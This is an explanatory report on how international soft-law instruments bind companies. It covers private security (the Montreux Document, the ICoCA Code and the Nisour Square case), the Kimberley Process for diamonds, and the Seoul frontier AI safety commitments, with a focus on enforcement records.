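# Binding companies to international commitments: private security, diamonds, online platforms and frontier AI

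## How an international instrument can bind a company

A treaty is an agreement between states, but companies now carry out much of the activity that states want to control. Private firms guard convoys in war zones, trade rough diamonds, run the platforms on which attackers broadcast their crimes, and train the most capable AI models. Since the early 2000s, governments have tried to govern such firms through hybrid instruments, which are international arrangements in which companies take part alongside states, and often civil society groups, without being bound by a treaty. Most of these instruments are soft law, written international commitments that no court can enforce as such.

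The instruments still vary in strength. One has excluded an entire country from the legal diamond trade, while another has no procedure for dealing with a signatory that breaks its commitments.

### Why companies stay outside treaties

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) covers agreements "concluded between States in written form", and under its Article 26 a treaty binds its parties. A company cannot be one of those parties. Under Article 3, agreements between states and "other subjects of international law" may still have legal force outside the Convention, so a lawyer could ask whether a deal between a government and a company is something like a treaty.

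In 1933, after mediation by the League of Nations, Iran signed an oil concession with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, and the United Kingdom argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952), the International Court of Justice held that the concession was only a contract. The United Kingdom was not a party to it, and Iran owed the British government nothing under it. The judges found by nine votes to five that they had no jurisdiction.

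The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, gives the usual view in *The Montreux Document in a nutshell* that companies "as such have no obligations under international law", though their employees do. For example, a guard who attacks civilians in a war commits a war crime, and states must prosecute the guard.

Not every lawyer accepts this. Alvarez (2011), in *Are Corporations “Subjects” of International Law?*, described American judges who ruled that companies could be held responsible for genocide, torture and war crimes, because acts forbidden to one person are also forbidden to a group. In 2018, the US Supreme Court ended this route for claims against foreign companies in *Jesner v. Arab Bank*. Alvarez thought the debate over whether a company is a "subject" of international law was "at best a distraction". According to *Corporate responsibility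 in public international law* (2020), states can create duties for companies directly by writing them into a treaty. The Swiss government and the ICRC chose not to seek such a treaty for private military companies. According to the ICRC, it would have taken many years to negotiate, and states were sharply divided on the subject.

A government that promises to destroy its own missiles can order its soldiers to do it, but if the promise concerns diamonds in a private mine or a model on a company's servers, the government must first pass a law, make sure the law reaches the company, and pay someone to enforce it. These steps can easily fail. The ICRC observes that states often find they lack the domestic legislation to deal with private military companies. Even a state with jurisdiction over a crime abroad may struggle to gather evidence during a war. Alsudais, writing on the legal status of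 multinational corporations, calls the resulting loss of accountability a "governance gap".

### The instruments

Six arrangements have tried to close that gap, or at least to work around it.

| Instrument | Date | Subject | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | Text agreed 2002 | Rough diamonds that finance rebel wars | States and the European Union; industry and civil society observe | Participants review one another |
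| Montreux Document | 2008 | Private military and security companies in armed conflict | States and international organisations | No appointed inspector |
| International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (the Code) | 2010; oversight body 2013 | Conduct of private security companies | Companies; governments and civil society groups join the oversight body | The oversight body, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), and outside certifiers |
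| Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace | 2018 | Security of computer networks | States, companies and civil society groups | No appointed inspector |
| Christchurch Call | 2019 | Terrorist and violent extremist content online | Governments and online platforms | No appointed inspector |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 2024 | Severe risks from the most capable AI models | AI developers | Developers report on themselves |

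Not all six instruments have company signatories. The Montreux Document restates the existing obligations of states that hire or host armed contractors, so companies and non-governmental organisations cannot formally join it (ICRC, *The Montreux Document*, 2009). Switzerland's foreign ministry, the FDFA, counts 61 states and three international organisations as supporters on its page *The Montreux Document*. Strictly, the document is not a hybrid instrument, but it is in the table because the Code grew out of it. ICoCA's *About us* traces the Code to a Swiss initiative involving several groups of stakeholders, and the Association followed three years after the Code.

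In the Kimberley Process too, only governments and the European Union are full participants. The diamond industry and campaigners are observers, but they have places in working groups and review teams, according to *A Guide to the Kimberly Process* (2013) by IMPACT, a Canadian campaign organisation. Participants check each other through visits, annual reports and trade statistics, according to *The Kimberley Process* by AWDC, the Antwerp diamond industry's own body.

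In the Seoul commitments, companies made the promises themselves, and the British and South Korean governments announced them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, lists the first sixteen developers to sign, including Amazon and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more had joined by February 2025.

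### Three senses of "binding"

Tarn, an invented company that supplies armed guards, signs an international pledge to vet every guard before arming them. When a job comes up abroad that leaves too little time for vetting, Tarn sends forty unvetted men and earns $2 million by doing so. The consequences for Tarn depend on the sense in which the pledge is binding.

An international instrument may bind a company *in law*. Suppose Tarn's home state has written the vetting rule into a statute. A prosecutor can then charge the company and a court can fine it, even if Tarn resigns from the pledge, because the duty now comes from the statute. The Kimberley scheme works this way. It is not a treaty, but it becomes binding through each participant's domestic law, as IMPACT points out. Under the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), participants should enact whatever laws the scheme needs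 and maintain "dissuasive and proportional penalties for transgressions". National law can therefore make a non-binding international text binding on companies, at least in countries that enforce that law.

An instrument can also bind a company *in contract*. In this case there is no statute, but the embassy that hired Tarn wrote the pledge into the contract, and Tarn belongs to an association whose rules repeat it. The embassy can cancel the job and withhold the fee, and the association can suspend Tarn. Neither can send anyone to prison, and either may decide to do nothing. A villager injured by one of the forty men has no contract with Tarn and may get little from the embassy or the association. The real association, ICoCA, is a non-profit body under Swiss civil law. Under *The Articles of Association*, it can take up an injured person's complaint and press the company to offer a remedy,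 but it "shall not impose a specific award on the parties". The Code "binds member companies", as the ICRC writes, in this contractual sense.

Strip away the statute and the contract, and the pledge may still bind *in practice*, if breaking it costs more than keeping it. Say that exposure would lose Tarn $6 million of later business. If the chance of exposure is one in four, the expected loss is $1.5 million, which is less than the $2 million gained, and a company that cares only about money breaks its word. At one in two the expected loss is $3 million and the same company keeps it. In general the pledge binds when

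*p × L > G*

where *p* is the chance of discovery, *L* the loss that discovery brings and *G* the gain from cheating. The wording of the pledge appears nowhere in this, except in so far as clear wording makes a breach easier to prove.

*Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010), a study of voluntary standards for business, noted that firms often follow norms that no law requires. Pressure from campaigners, customers' requirements and the rules of industry associations can make such norms "mandatory in practice". This happens to some extent in private security, where a growing number of public and private clients insist on ICoCA membership, according to the Swiss ministry FDFA's *Code of conduct obliges private security companies to respect human rights*. When a client puts that requirement in the contract, the third sort of binding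 can become the second.

The pressure can also push firms to break a commitment. Abbott and Snidal distinguish technical standards, such as a common plug, from standards of restraint. The more firms use the common plug, the more reason the next firm has to adopt it. Standards of restraint lack this pull because each firm benefits from the others' restraint and can gain more by abandoning its own, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same problem in AI laboratories' voluntary commitments. When one laboratory weakens its safety standards, its rivals face market incentives to follow. In the formula, *G* rises for everyone who still keeps the promise. The paper also credits these laboratories with investing more in safety than any law required, so market incentives alone do not determine their conduct.

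### The usual sequence of sanctions

Bodies that enforce a pledge without a court tend to escalate in the same order. They ask the company for an explanation, then for a corrective plan with a deadline. If that fails, they suspend the company and then expel it. Finally, buyers or other traders stop dealing with it.

Under ICoCA's Articles, the secretariat raises a concern with the company and tries to settle it through dialogue. The executive director refers alleged violations to the board, which can request corrective action within a fixed period. If the company takes no reasonable action in that time, or acts in bad faith, the board must open suspension proceedings. In complaint cases, the board may also end the company's membership. The LBMA, London's trade association for the bullion market, follows a similar order under its membership rules. It gives a written warning with a time limit,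 and may then suspend the member or terminate its membership. It can also suspend a member just to gain time for an investigation.

Loss of the market differs from the earlier steps because the body in charge may not control it. In the Kimberley scheme, suspension brings loss of the market with it. The scheme's chair reported in *CAR Administrative Decision* (Nhlapo, 2013) that participants had approved a temporary suspension of the Central African Republic, which had been under a notice of enhanced vigilance since 18 April 2013. According to the trade magazine JCK, the suspension took away the country's right to export its diamonds to member countries. ICoCA cannot shut a company out of its market in this way. If a company's clients never ask about membership, an expelled company loses little more than a logo. A company that does not fear expulsion also has little reason to respond to the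 milder steps, including the first letter.

Under the Seoul commitments, each signatory sets thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable without further safeguards. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below them. Nobody is responsible for responding if a signatory breaks this promise.

### What makes up an enforcement record

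An enforcement record is what a regime has done about breaches. Abbott and Snidal list the functions of any regulator as making rules, promoting and implementing them, monitoring, judging compliance and imposing sanctions. A record that covers these functions shows who has which obligations, who monitors compliance, what the monitors found, what sanctions were imposed and how they affected the offender.

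Defining what counts as a breach is harder than it seems. In 2023, fifteen AI companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments, but the first round, in July, covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time. A company could therefore skip a promised step on a weaker model without breaking its commitments. Outside researchers checked compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). In private security, ICoCA's own secretariat checks compliance and can start a field review unless the board objects.

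ICoCA's board may issue a statement on the outcome of a company's review, subject to confidentiality rules, but it does not have to, so the findings may never become public. Counting sanctions can also mislead. ICoCA can suspend a company that leaves its dues unpaid for sixty days after a notice, so a count of suspensions would mix late payers with companies whose guards had abused someone.

The Central African Republic's suspension shows that even the Kimberley Process' heaviest penalty can fail to stop a country's diamonds from being traded abroad. A year after the suspension, members and observers meeting in Shanghai noted that the country was still producing diamonds and that there was information about international shipments containing them, according to the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on ensuring that diamonds from the Central African Republic* (2014). A list of sanctions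 cannot show how much the suspension still cost the country.

Small numbers of suspensions are the hardest to interpret. Suppose two associations each have a hundred member companies, and each suspends two in a year. In the first, inspectors caught the only two companies that broke the rules, while in the second they caught two of forty. If the second association doubles its field visits and suspends five companies the next year, its record will look worse even though its policing has improved.

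A regime may impose few or no sanctions because violations go unnoticed, or because its members cannot agree to act. *Paddles for Kimberley*, a reform agenda that criticised the Kimberley Process's handling of crises in Venezuela and Zimbabwe, described both problems. It said that there were other crises nobody had yet brought to public attention, and that a handful of participants could block solutions because every decision needed consensus. A low number of sanctions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many inspections took place, who chose the sites, whether victims had anywhere to complain, and how many votes it takes to punish a member.

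## Deciding which state answers for a company: the Montreux Document

A security company may have its head office in one country, its client in another and its guards in a third. If one of those guards kills a bystander, each of the three governments can expect another to deal with it. Switzerland and the ICRC addressed this problem before they asked companies to promise anything. The resulting Montreux Document lists each government's obligations.

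The Swiss government ordered the initiative in December 2005, when the growing use of armed contractors in wars had raised fears for civilians, according to *Private military and security companies* (2026) by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA). Officials from 17 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, South Africa, Iraq and Afghanistan, helped draft the text. The organisers wanted states that security companies affected most or that had experience of dealing with them, according to the ICRC. The 17 states agreed on the text by consensus in Montreux, Switzerland, on 17 September 2008. Others can join by sending a letter to the FDFA, and the number of states has since grown to 61. Two trade associations of security companies also backed the document early on, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Swiss Initiative comes alive*.

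The first part of the document has 27 statements of existing law, which already bound states before 2008. ICRC's *Montreux Document in a nutshell* notes that this law applies to a state whether or not the state supports the document. The second part has 73 good practices. These are optional, and the drafters accepted that some states could not follow all of them.

### What each state owes

A *contracting state* hires the company. It must not hire one for jobs that the laws of war reserve for state officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. One of the good practices is to consider more than the lowest price when choosing a company. The contracting state must also make reparation to victims if the guards' acts count in law as its own. They do if the guards belong to its armed forces, exercise governmental authority on its behalf, or act on its specific instructions or under its effective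 control, but not merely because the state hired the company.

A *territorial state* is one where the company operates. Its laws must allow its courts to punish grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, such as the wilful killing of a civilian, and it must search for suspects. As a good practice, it can make a company post a bond, which the company loses if its guards misbehave. A government may be too weak during a war to vet companies itself, so the drafters allowed it to rely on what the contracting state knows about them.

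A company's *home state* is the country where it is registered or, if its managers work mainly in another country, that other country. This makes it harder for a company to choose a lenient home state just by registering there. The home state must do what it can to suppress violations of the laws of war by its companies, for instance through administrative penalties. The suggested good practices include licensing companies that sell security services abroad.

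Much of the law that the Montreux Document restates is the same for contracting, territorial and home states. Each must ensure respect for the laws of war, punish grave breaches and look for suspects, as must every other state. Their powers over companies differ more. A contracting state can cancel the contract, a territorial state can withdraw the permit to operate, and a home state can refuse the export licence. The document therefore does not single out one government as responsible. A victim may be able to seek help from several governments, but each can wait for the others to act.

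### Nisour Square

The drafters were between meetings on 16 September 2007, when guards from Blackwater, an American company, opened fire in Nisour Square, a traffic circle in Baghdad. D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Slatten* (2017), the appeal ruling in the criminal case, describes the events. Blackwater protected American diplomats under a contract with the State Department. After a car bomb went off near one of the diplomats, the leader of a support team ignored his orders and took four armoured vehicles to the square. Shots from the convoy killed the driver of a white Kia. The guards then fired on the car with rifles and grenades, and shot people who were seeking cover or trying to escape. One guard radioed that the team was under fire, but others could find no attacker. Fourteen civilians died and at least 17 were wounded, according to UN Geneva (2020). In a letter to the Senate, the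 U.S. Department of Justice (2017) called it "a tragic unprovoked shooting".

The United States was both the contracting state and the home state, and Iraq was the territorial state.

Iraq would normally have prosecuted, because the killings happened on its soil. But in June 2004 the Coalition Provisional Authority (2004), the American-led administration that ran Iraq after the invasion, had issued an order that protected foreign contractors from Iraqi courts for acts "pursuant to the terms and conditions" of their contracts. If the state that had sent the contractors certified that they had acted under the contract, Iraqi courts had to accept this as conclusive, even if a prosecutor argued that no contract to guard diplomats includes shooting people as they flee. Only that state could waive the immunity, and it had to do so in writing. Iraq therefore needed Washington's consent to put the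 guards on trial. Paul Dickinson, a lawyer for the victims, told Democracy Now! (2020) that the men could have faced charges only in the United States.

American prosecutors also had a jurisdiction problem, since most US criminal law does not apply abroad. A 2000 statute let them charge civilians who worked abroad for the Defense Department or its contractors. After contractors hired by the Interior Department took part in the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison, Congress extended the statute in 2004 to other agencies' contractors, but only so far as their employment "relates to supporting the mission of the Department of Defense overseas". The Blackwater guards, who worked for the State Department, argued that the law did not cover them.

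The appeal judges disagreed because by 2007 the military's mission in Iraq included rebuilding the country, which the diplomats were also working on. Blackwater's escorts had also freed up soldiers who used to guard the diplomats. This reasoning depends heavily on the circumstances in Iraq. If the same guards had killed someone in a country where the American military had no mission, the statute might not have applied to them.

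The State Department had required the guards to give statements straight after the shooting, and in 2009 a judge dismissed the charges because those compelled statements had tainted the evidence. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and new prosecutors took it to a new grand jury. In 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of first-degree murder, and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter, attempted manslaughter and a firearms offence. Slatten received a life sentence, and the others received thirty years and a day each.

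In 2017 the D.C. Circuit upheld jurisdiction but threw out Slatten's conviction. Another guard had said soon after the attack that he, not Slatten, fired the first shots, and the judges held that Slatten should have had a separate trial where jurors could hear this. They also found the thirty-year sentences unconstitutionally harsh and ordered new ones. By late 2020 Slatten was again serving life for murder, according to Salon's *Attorney for Blackwater murder victim* (2020). President Trump granted all four men "full and unconditional pardons" on 22 December 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Presidential Pardons*.

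Jelena Aparac, who chaired the UN's expert group on mercenaries, called the pardons "an affront to justice". She and her colleagues argued that the Geneva Conventions oblige states to hold war criminals accountable even when they work as private contractors. The Montreux Document restates that duty and calls for penalties that match the gravity of the crime, but it has no provision on pardons. The immunity order had already barred the territorial state from prosecuting, and the contracting and home states were the same country, so one president's decision was enough to end the punishment.

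The document might not have changed much had it existed in 2007. Under two of its good practices, states that negotiate immunity agreements should deal with jurisdiction in a way that keeps contractors accountable. The ICRC's commentary adds that at least one of the states should be able to prosecute. The United States could and did prosecute, so the case would probably have met that standard. The defendants were four guards, not Blackwater itself, and the document includes criminal liability for companies only as something for states to consider. It is also unclear whether the United States owed reparations under the law the document restates. The team leader had disobeyed orders, so a claimant would probably have had to show that guarding diplomats was an exercise of governmental authority, or that American officials had effective control over the guards.

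### No inspector and no reports

A state that supports the Montreux Document does not have to report on what it has done, and nobody is responsible for checking whether it follows the rules. The model letter for joining is a single paragraph expressing support. In 2014 the participants set up the Montreux Document Forum, which FDFA describes as a platform for "informal exchange". Switzerland and the ICRC chair it, and the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance (DCAF) runs its secretariat, which advises governments, holds workshops and produces studies. The Forum also has a network for the national authorities that supervise security companies. It has no means of dealing with a regulator that is unwilling to act, so the Montreux Document has no enforcement record of its own.

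Some of the states that matter most are also missing. DCAF's June 2020 list of the 56 participating states did not include Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Israel or Colombia. Russia is the home state of the Wagner Group, the best-known military company of recent years. The law in the first part of the document applies to Russia anyway, but Russia had not given even political support to the rest.

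Swiss officials answered some of these criticisms in an interview for the document's fifteenth anniversary, FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*. Franz Perrez said the document had "laid to rest" the widespread view that such companies worked in a legal vacuum. He added that 46 of the 59 states then participating had a specific law on them. Gabriel Lüchinger said that Wagner did not call the whole document into question. He pointed out that smaller local companies provide most security services and can be useful if states regulate them properly. That is a fair description of the industry, but a few large companies in war zones may do much of the worst harm.

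The figure of 46 laws also does not show how many existed before 2008 or how strictly governments enforce them. Switzerland itself had no federal rules on such companies when Aegis, a large British contractor, opened an office there in 2010, and the Swiss law came into force only in 2015. Perrez also cited an unnamed study that linked national implementation of the document to less violence against civilians.

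The Swiss are right that the law existed, and in 2008 it was useful to have that in writing, with the agreement of both Iraq and the United States. But the FDFA also concedes that supervision of private security companies "remains fragmentary" and that in many cases neither the companies nor their staff face proper consequences for violations.

### Restating the law or writing a treaty

The alternative was to negotiate new obligations, which the United Nations has been trying to do for years. An earlier working group could consider a legally binding instrument (UN Human Rights Council, *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental working group*). The Human Rights Council created a new group in 2017 and renewed its mandate in 2020 and 2023 (ICoCA, 2025). This group is to work out the content of a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof" (UN Human Rights Council, 2022), so delegates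 have been negotiating a text without having settled whether it will be legally binding.

They had a first draft by 2022 and a revised fourth draft in July 2024. A fifth was circulating among EU governments in November 2025, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Fifth draft Instrument on an International Regulatory Framework* (2025). When the group met from 27 to 30 April 2026, some states said parts of the text clashed with their domestic law or existing international obligations. Others feared needless burdens on companies operating lawfully, DCAF's *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026) reports. The Montreux drafters took less than three years from their first meeting to the final text.

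A treaty could still create duties that a restatement of existing law cannot. Under the Montreux Document, a state need only consider giving its courts jurisdiction over serious crimes that contractors commit abroad. A treaty could require the state to grant that jurisdiction, and prosecutors in a case like Nisour Square would then not have to prove a link to a military mission. DCAF wants the UN text to let courts try crimes under international law even when a foreigner committed them in another country. It also wants clear rules on when companies and superiors are criminally responsible, and stronger rights for victims.

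Even so, a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, and a state that shelters an abusive company has little reason to ratify it. A treaty might not have prevented the pardons either. DCAF notes that international law already forbids amnesties for war crimes, but the Blackwater guards were convicted of ordinary murder and manslaughter under American law, and a pardon after a trial differs from an amnesty. Restating the law first was sensible because it produced a usable text quickly and did not stop anyone from negotiating a treaty later. It left each state to decide whether to close the gaps in its national jurisdiction.

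### New services and new technology

Some of the criticism in 2026 concerned work that the drafters hardly had in mind in 2008. DCAF says security companies now distribute humanitarian aid, manage borders, run detention services and sell cyber services, and argues that the existing instruments need a more up-to-date framework alongside them. The Montreux definition is fairly broad. It covers any private business that provides military or security services, whatever the business calls itself, and its non-exhaustive list of examples already includes detention. But the document was written for armed conflict, and the laws of war do not apply at a peaceful border, where a government would have to rely on human rights law and on good practices that it is free to ignore.

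Surveillance is a bigger omission. Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* points out that surveillance technology hardly featured in these companies' services when the UN group began in 2017, but that surveillance and processing personal data are now central to their work. The campaign group objects that the revised fifth draft does not reflect this change, and wants privacy to be a real safeguard and not just a limit on transparency. The same objection applies to the Montreux Document, which mentions privacy only as a reason to redact published information. Privacy International modelled some of its proposed additions on the draft's rules for weapons. Mosidze (2025) criticises those rules in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*, which examines the fifth draft and calls for stronger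 standards to stop these companies from contributing to the spread of weapons.

The participating states said in 2008 that they were ready to revise the Montreux Document if new developments required it. In the anniversary interview, Perrez proposed a more modest step, that national regulators exchange views on such developments in the Forum.

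## Signing companies up to a code and checking them: private security

The Montreux Document restates existing law, and security companies cannot join it, so they make no promises under it. The International Code of Conduct filled that gap by having companies make promises themselves. Hundreds signed the Code before anyone was checking compliance, and far fewer later joined ICoCA, its oversight body. ICoCA certifies companies' management systems, monitors their work and handles complaints.

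### What a company promises

The Code applies in "complex environments", places where unrest, disaster or weak government has undermined the rule of law. Guards must take all reasonable steps to avoid using force, and any force they use must be proportionate to the threat and no more than strictly necessary. They may fire at a person only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to stop a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. The Blackwater guards who shot people running from Nisour Square would have broken this rule even if the first car had been a real threat.

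A company may guard, transport or question detainees only if a state has hired it to do so and its staff have training in the relevant law. Other guards may hold someone only to stop violence, or after an attack or crime against them, their clients or the property they protect. They must hand the person to the authorities as soon as they can.

Before arming anyone, a company must check whether that person has any criminal convictions, a dishonourable discharge or earlier dismissals for breaking the Code's principles. It must also choose its subcontractors carefully. Under paragraph 20, it must not knowingly take on a contract if performing it would "directly and materially conflict" with the Code, the law or human rights.

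The company must also run a grievance procedure for its own staff and for outsiders, and publish the details on its website. In October 2025 ICoCA's board backed an amendment that would allow other channels because, according to the minutes, few people use the internet in many countries and some security companies prefer not to have a website (ICoCA, 2026). At the same meeting the board agreed to cut the words "when hiring personnel" from the ban on discrimination, because they seemed to permit discrimination against existing staff. Both changes still needed the members' approval.

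### Who runs the Association

Governments, companies and civil society groups each hold four of the twelve seats on ICoCA's board. In its annual report for the year to October 2025, ICoCA (2025) listed government directors from Switzerland, the United States and the United Kingdom, with the fourth government seat vacant. The industry seats go to different regions of the world. A compliance committee with two directors from each group handles certification, monitoring and complaints.

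No group can outvote the other two, but any group can hold up a decision by staying away, because a resolution needs at least eight directors in the meeting, including two from each group. The minutes of the April 2026 meeting (ICoCA, 2026) show that too few industry directors attended for the board to formally adopt anything. One of them had sent two alternates, but they did not count towards the quorum. Even the minutes of the previous meeting had to be confirmed by email. Nothing suggests that the absences were tactical, but a decision to suspend a company would also have had to wait.

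Companies can join at three levels. *Certified members* have passed an outside audit as well as ICoCA's own checks, *transitional members* are working towards certification, and *affiliates* commit to the Code without an outside audit. At the end of October 2025 ICoCA had 85 certified members, 22 transitional members and 70 affiliates, 177 companies in all, so more than half had not passed the outside audit. Some affiliates never move up because they cannot afford the work certification requires or their clients do not ask for it. By April 2026 the total had reached 189 and certified members were in the majority. Belize and Panama joined over the same months, raising the number of member governments from eight to ten.

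### What the certificate covers

Suppose Tarn, the invented company from earlier, wants to become a certified member. It hires a certification body that ICoCA accepts, whose auditors test Tarn's management system against one of three standards: PSC.1 (an American standard for security work on land), ISO 18788 (its international counterpart) or ISO 28007 (which covers armed guards on ships). Tarn takes the certificate to ICoCA, whose staff compare Tarn's policies with the Code and may ask for more. If they are satisfied, Tarn receives an ICoCA certificate that lasts three years, provided the certification body's certificate stays valid. Tarn must also submit a self-assessment every year. ICoCA (2020) reported that over 90% of members completed theirs on time when the requirement was introduced.

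In 2025 a company in ICoCA asked it to recognise a Chinese national standard, GB/T 42675. About 95% of that standard overlaps with ISO 18788, but its drafters replaced references to international law, and to bodies like ICoCA, with Chinese equivalents. That difference matters more than the overlap because ICoCA's code is based on international human rights law. The compliance committee split five to one on the request, but the minutes do not show which way.

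Being "ICoCA certified" can mean less than a client might assume. The certificate that ICoCA (2025) issued to Triple Canopy, an American contractor, attests that the company's "systems and policies" meet standards derived from the Code, not that somebody has checked how its guards behave wherever they work. It covers only security services in Iraq and Kuwait. The underlying PSC.1 certificate covers bodyguards and mobile teams in Iraq, but only static guarding in Kuwait. If Triple Canopy sent guards to another unstable country, its commitments under the Code would still apply, but the certificate would not cover their work there.

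Auditing a system is still useful because an auditor can find out whether a company has rules on opening fire, trains its guards in them and keeps records of shootings. A company without such records cannot discipline anyone for a shooting or learn much from it. But a guard at a checkpoint can ignore a well-written rule, and an auditor at head office will probably never know unless somebody reports it.

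An earlier version of ICoCA's *Certification* page claimed more for the certificate than the current one does, offering clients assurance that a company's "procedures and practices" complied with the Code. The current page separates the outside audit from ICoCA's own oversight. It says certification "is not a one-time compliance exercise" because monitoring, regular reporting and complaints continue after the audit, with civil society involved. ICoCA has 60 civil society members in 25 countries who can pass on what they hear, and complaints can come from countries that don't appear on the certificate. This continuing oversight is a good safeguard if the monitoring finds what the auditors miss.

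### Complaints and terminations

Anyone who has suffered harm, or who believes that a member or affiliate has broken the Code or is about to, can complain to ICoCA. According to ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint*, its staff keep the information confidential and act only with the consent of the person concerned. They work in English, French, Spanish, Italian and German, but not Arabic, although more ICoCA companies operate in Iraq than in any other country. They may ask a civil society member to help with other languages.

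The figures below come from ICoCA's annual report for 2022 (ICoCA 2023) and its later summary for 2025. A "compliance concern" is a possible breach that ICoCA is following up, whether or not anyone has complained.

| | 2022 | November 2024 to October 2025 | Calendar year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 5 | 9, plus 9 not accepted | 14 |
| Complaints against member companies | 3 | Not stated | 10 |
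| Active compliance concerns | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Concerns about misconduct by personnel | 1 | Not stated | 10 |
| Companies whose membership or affiliation ended by termination | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The nine complaints that ICoCA turned away in 2024–25 concerned organisations that were not private security companies. The annual report does not show how many of the other nine complaints ICoCA upheld. Many of the issues it has dealt with are labour disputes, such as those over unpaid wages, so some of the victims are guards.

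ICoCA attributed one of the five terminations in 2022 to a lack of cooperation in good faith. It said only that the other four, and the one in 2025, were not for failing to submit a self-assessment. The 2025 termination probably came in November or December, since the annual report listed none through October. A client therefore cannot tell from the three summaries whether ICoCA has ever expelled a company because its guards hurt someone. The summaries also have no line for suspensions.

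The running totals are also hard to reconcile. ICoCA counted 48 complaints from 2015 to the end of 2024. Adding 14 for 2025 would make 62, but ICoCA gives 57. That total would fit the nine complaints in the annual report, so the two summaries of 2025 may count different things. With so few complaints, counting them differently can make it look as if companies' conduct has changed.

The number of concerns about misconduct rose from one in 2022 to ten in 2025. ICoCA's industry membership grew by nearly 18% a year over roughly that period, which is much too slow to explain the rise. Guards may have behaved worse, but it seems at least as likely that detection improved, which would be good news.

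Other figures suggest that ICoCA still learns of very few incidents. For 2024 it lists two use-of-force incidents reported by companies. Its members and affiliates, many of which use armed guards, work in Iraq, Somalia, South Sudan and around a hundred other territories. Two incidents in a year is hard to believe unless companies are required to report only the most serious ones or fail to report many.

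When a director asked in April 2026 how often recertification turned up problems, the secretariat replied that significant issues were rare because it monitors these companies continuously and they had already met the requirements once. Seventeen companies had recently passed. The secretariat saw a weak point in certified companies that subcontract work to smaller firms, and wanted stronger oversight there. Even if a large company has excellent rules, the guards on site may work for a subcontractor.

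### Ten staff and 106 territories

ICoCA's updated budget for 2025 was CHF 1.89 million, which has to pay for the whole organisation. That is about CHF 10,700 for each of the 177 companies, or CHF 18,000 for each of the 106 territories where they operate. Ten or fewer people worked there full-time in 2024, and their pay took up about 60% of spending. Travel spending fell from CHF 134,259 in 2023 to CHF 77,447 in 2024. Operating expenses rose and may include some fieldwork, but sums like these are far too small to inspect all the companies.

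The staff travelled widely in the year to October 2025, visiting Ukraine, Egypt, Ghana, Senegal, Brazil, four countries in Southeast Asia and several other countries. Most trips were for training, conferences or meetings with regulators and possible members. The annual report describes only one field review of how a company was working at a named site.

The audited accounts for 2024 show where the money came from:

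| Source | 2023 (CHF) | 2024 (CHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Company dues and other fees | 688,661 | 682,345 |
| United Kingdom | 552,912 | 455,235 |
| Switzerland | 380,909 | 378,000 |
| United States | 200,762 | 108,167 |

The American contribution fell by 46%, and the United States is not listed among ICoCA's funders for 2025, although an American official kept a seat on the board. ICoCA covered a 2024 deficit of CHF 265,540 from its reserve, which fell to CHF 236,313, too little to cover another deficit of that size.

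The European Union has provided new funding for two four-year projects, worth EUR 3.5 million and EUR 3.7 million, which ICoCA shares with partner organisations. One trains civil society groups to document abuses involving security companies, which could lead to better complaints. The other deals with security risks around the mining of critical raw materials. Neither project provides general funding for inspecting members.

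The companies provided 39% of ICoCA's income in 2024, so it loses a fee whenever it expels one. Small companies pay most of the dues and no single one matters much to the budget, which limits the conflict of interest, though expelling many at once would still hurt ICoCA's finances. The companies also hire their own certification bodies, which have a more direct reason to keep a client happy.

### The review at North Mara

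The one field review in the annual report took place at North Mara, a gold mine in northern Tanzania. The Canadian company Barrick owns 84% of the mine and the Tanzanian government owns the rest. SGA Tanzania, which belongs to a certified ICoCA member, provides the private guards. Armed Tanzanian police also protect the mine, under an agreement with the company that runs it. According to Coumans (2024), in *Reported Violence against Indigenous Kuria by Mine Police*, a brief for the campaign group MiningWatch Canada, Barrick acknowledges that the mine gives the police allowances and in-kind support.

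In April 2024 United Nations human rights experts wrote to Barrick about allegations of killings, torture, arbitrary detention and sexual violence at the mine. According to Engineering News' *Allegations of human rights abuses 'unfounded', Barrick Gold tells UNHRC*, the letter concerned both security forces and private contractors and mentioned twelve deaths. Barrick replied that the allegations were "misdirected, unfounded" and "lacked substance". ICoCA noted that the letter named SGA, but found it unclear what SGA's guards were alleged to have done.

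ICoCA's staff interviewed civil society groups that knew the area, then visited the mine from 11 to 13 December 2024. There they spoke to guards, managers, police and community representatives, and attended a community meeting. They wanted to know whether the guards' conduct and SGA's management met the Code, and whether paragraph 20 allowed SGA to hold this contract. Their remit covered private security and how it fitted into Barrick's wider arrangements, and they did not investigate the police.

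In its summary of the review, ICoCA (2024) reported "no credible evidence" that SGA had taken part in human rights abuses, and no conflict with paragraph 20. SGA's guards at North Mara carry no weapons, not even batons, and have orders to disengage from violence. If intruders refuse to leave or threaten anyone, the guards call the police, who take over. ICoCA saw what appeared to be a clear division of command between the guards and the police.

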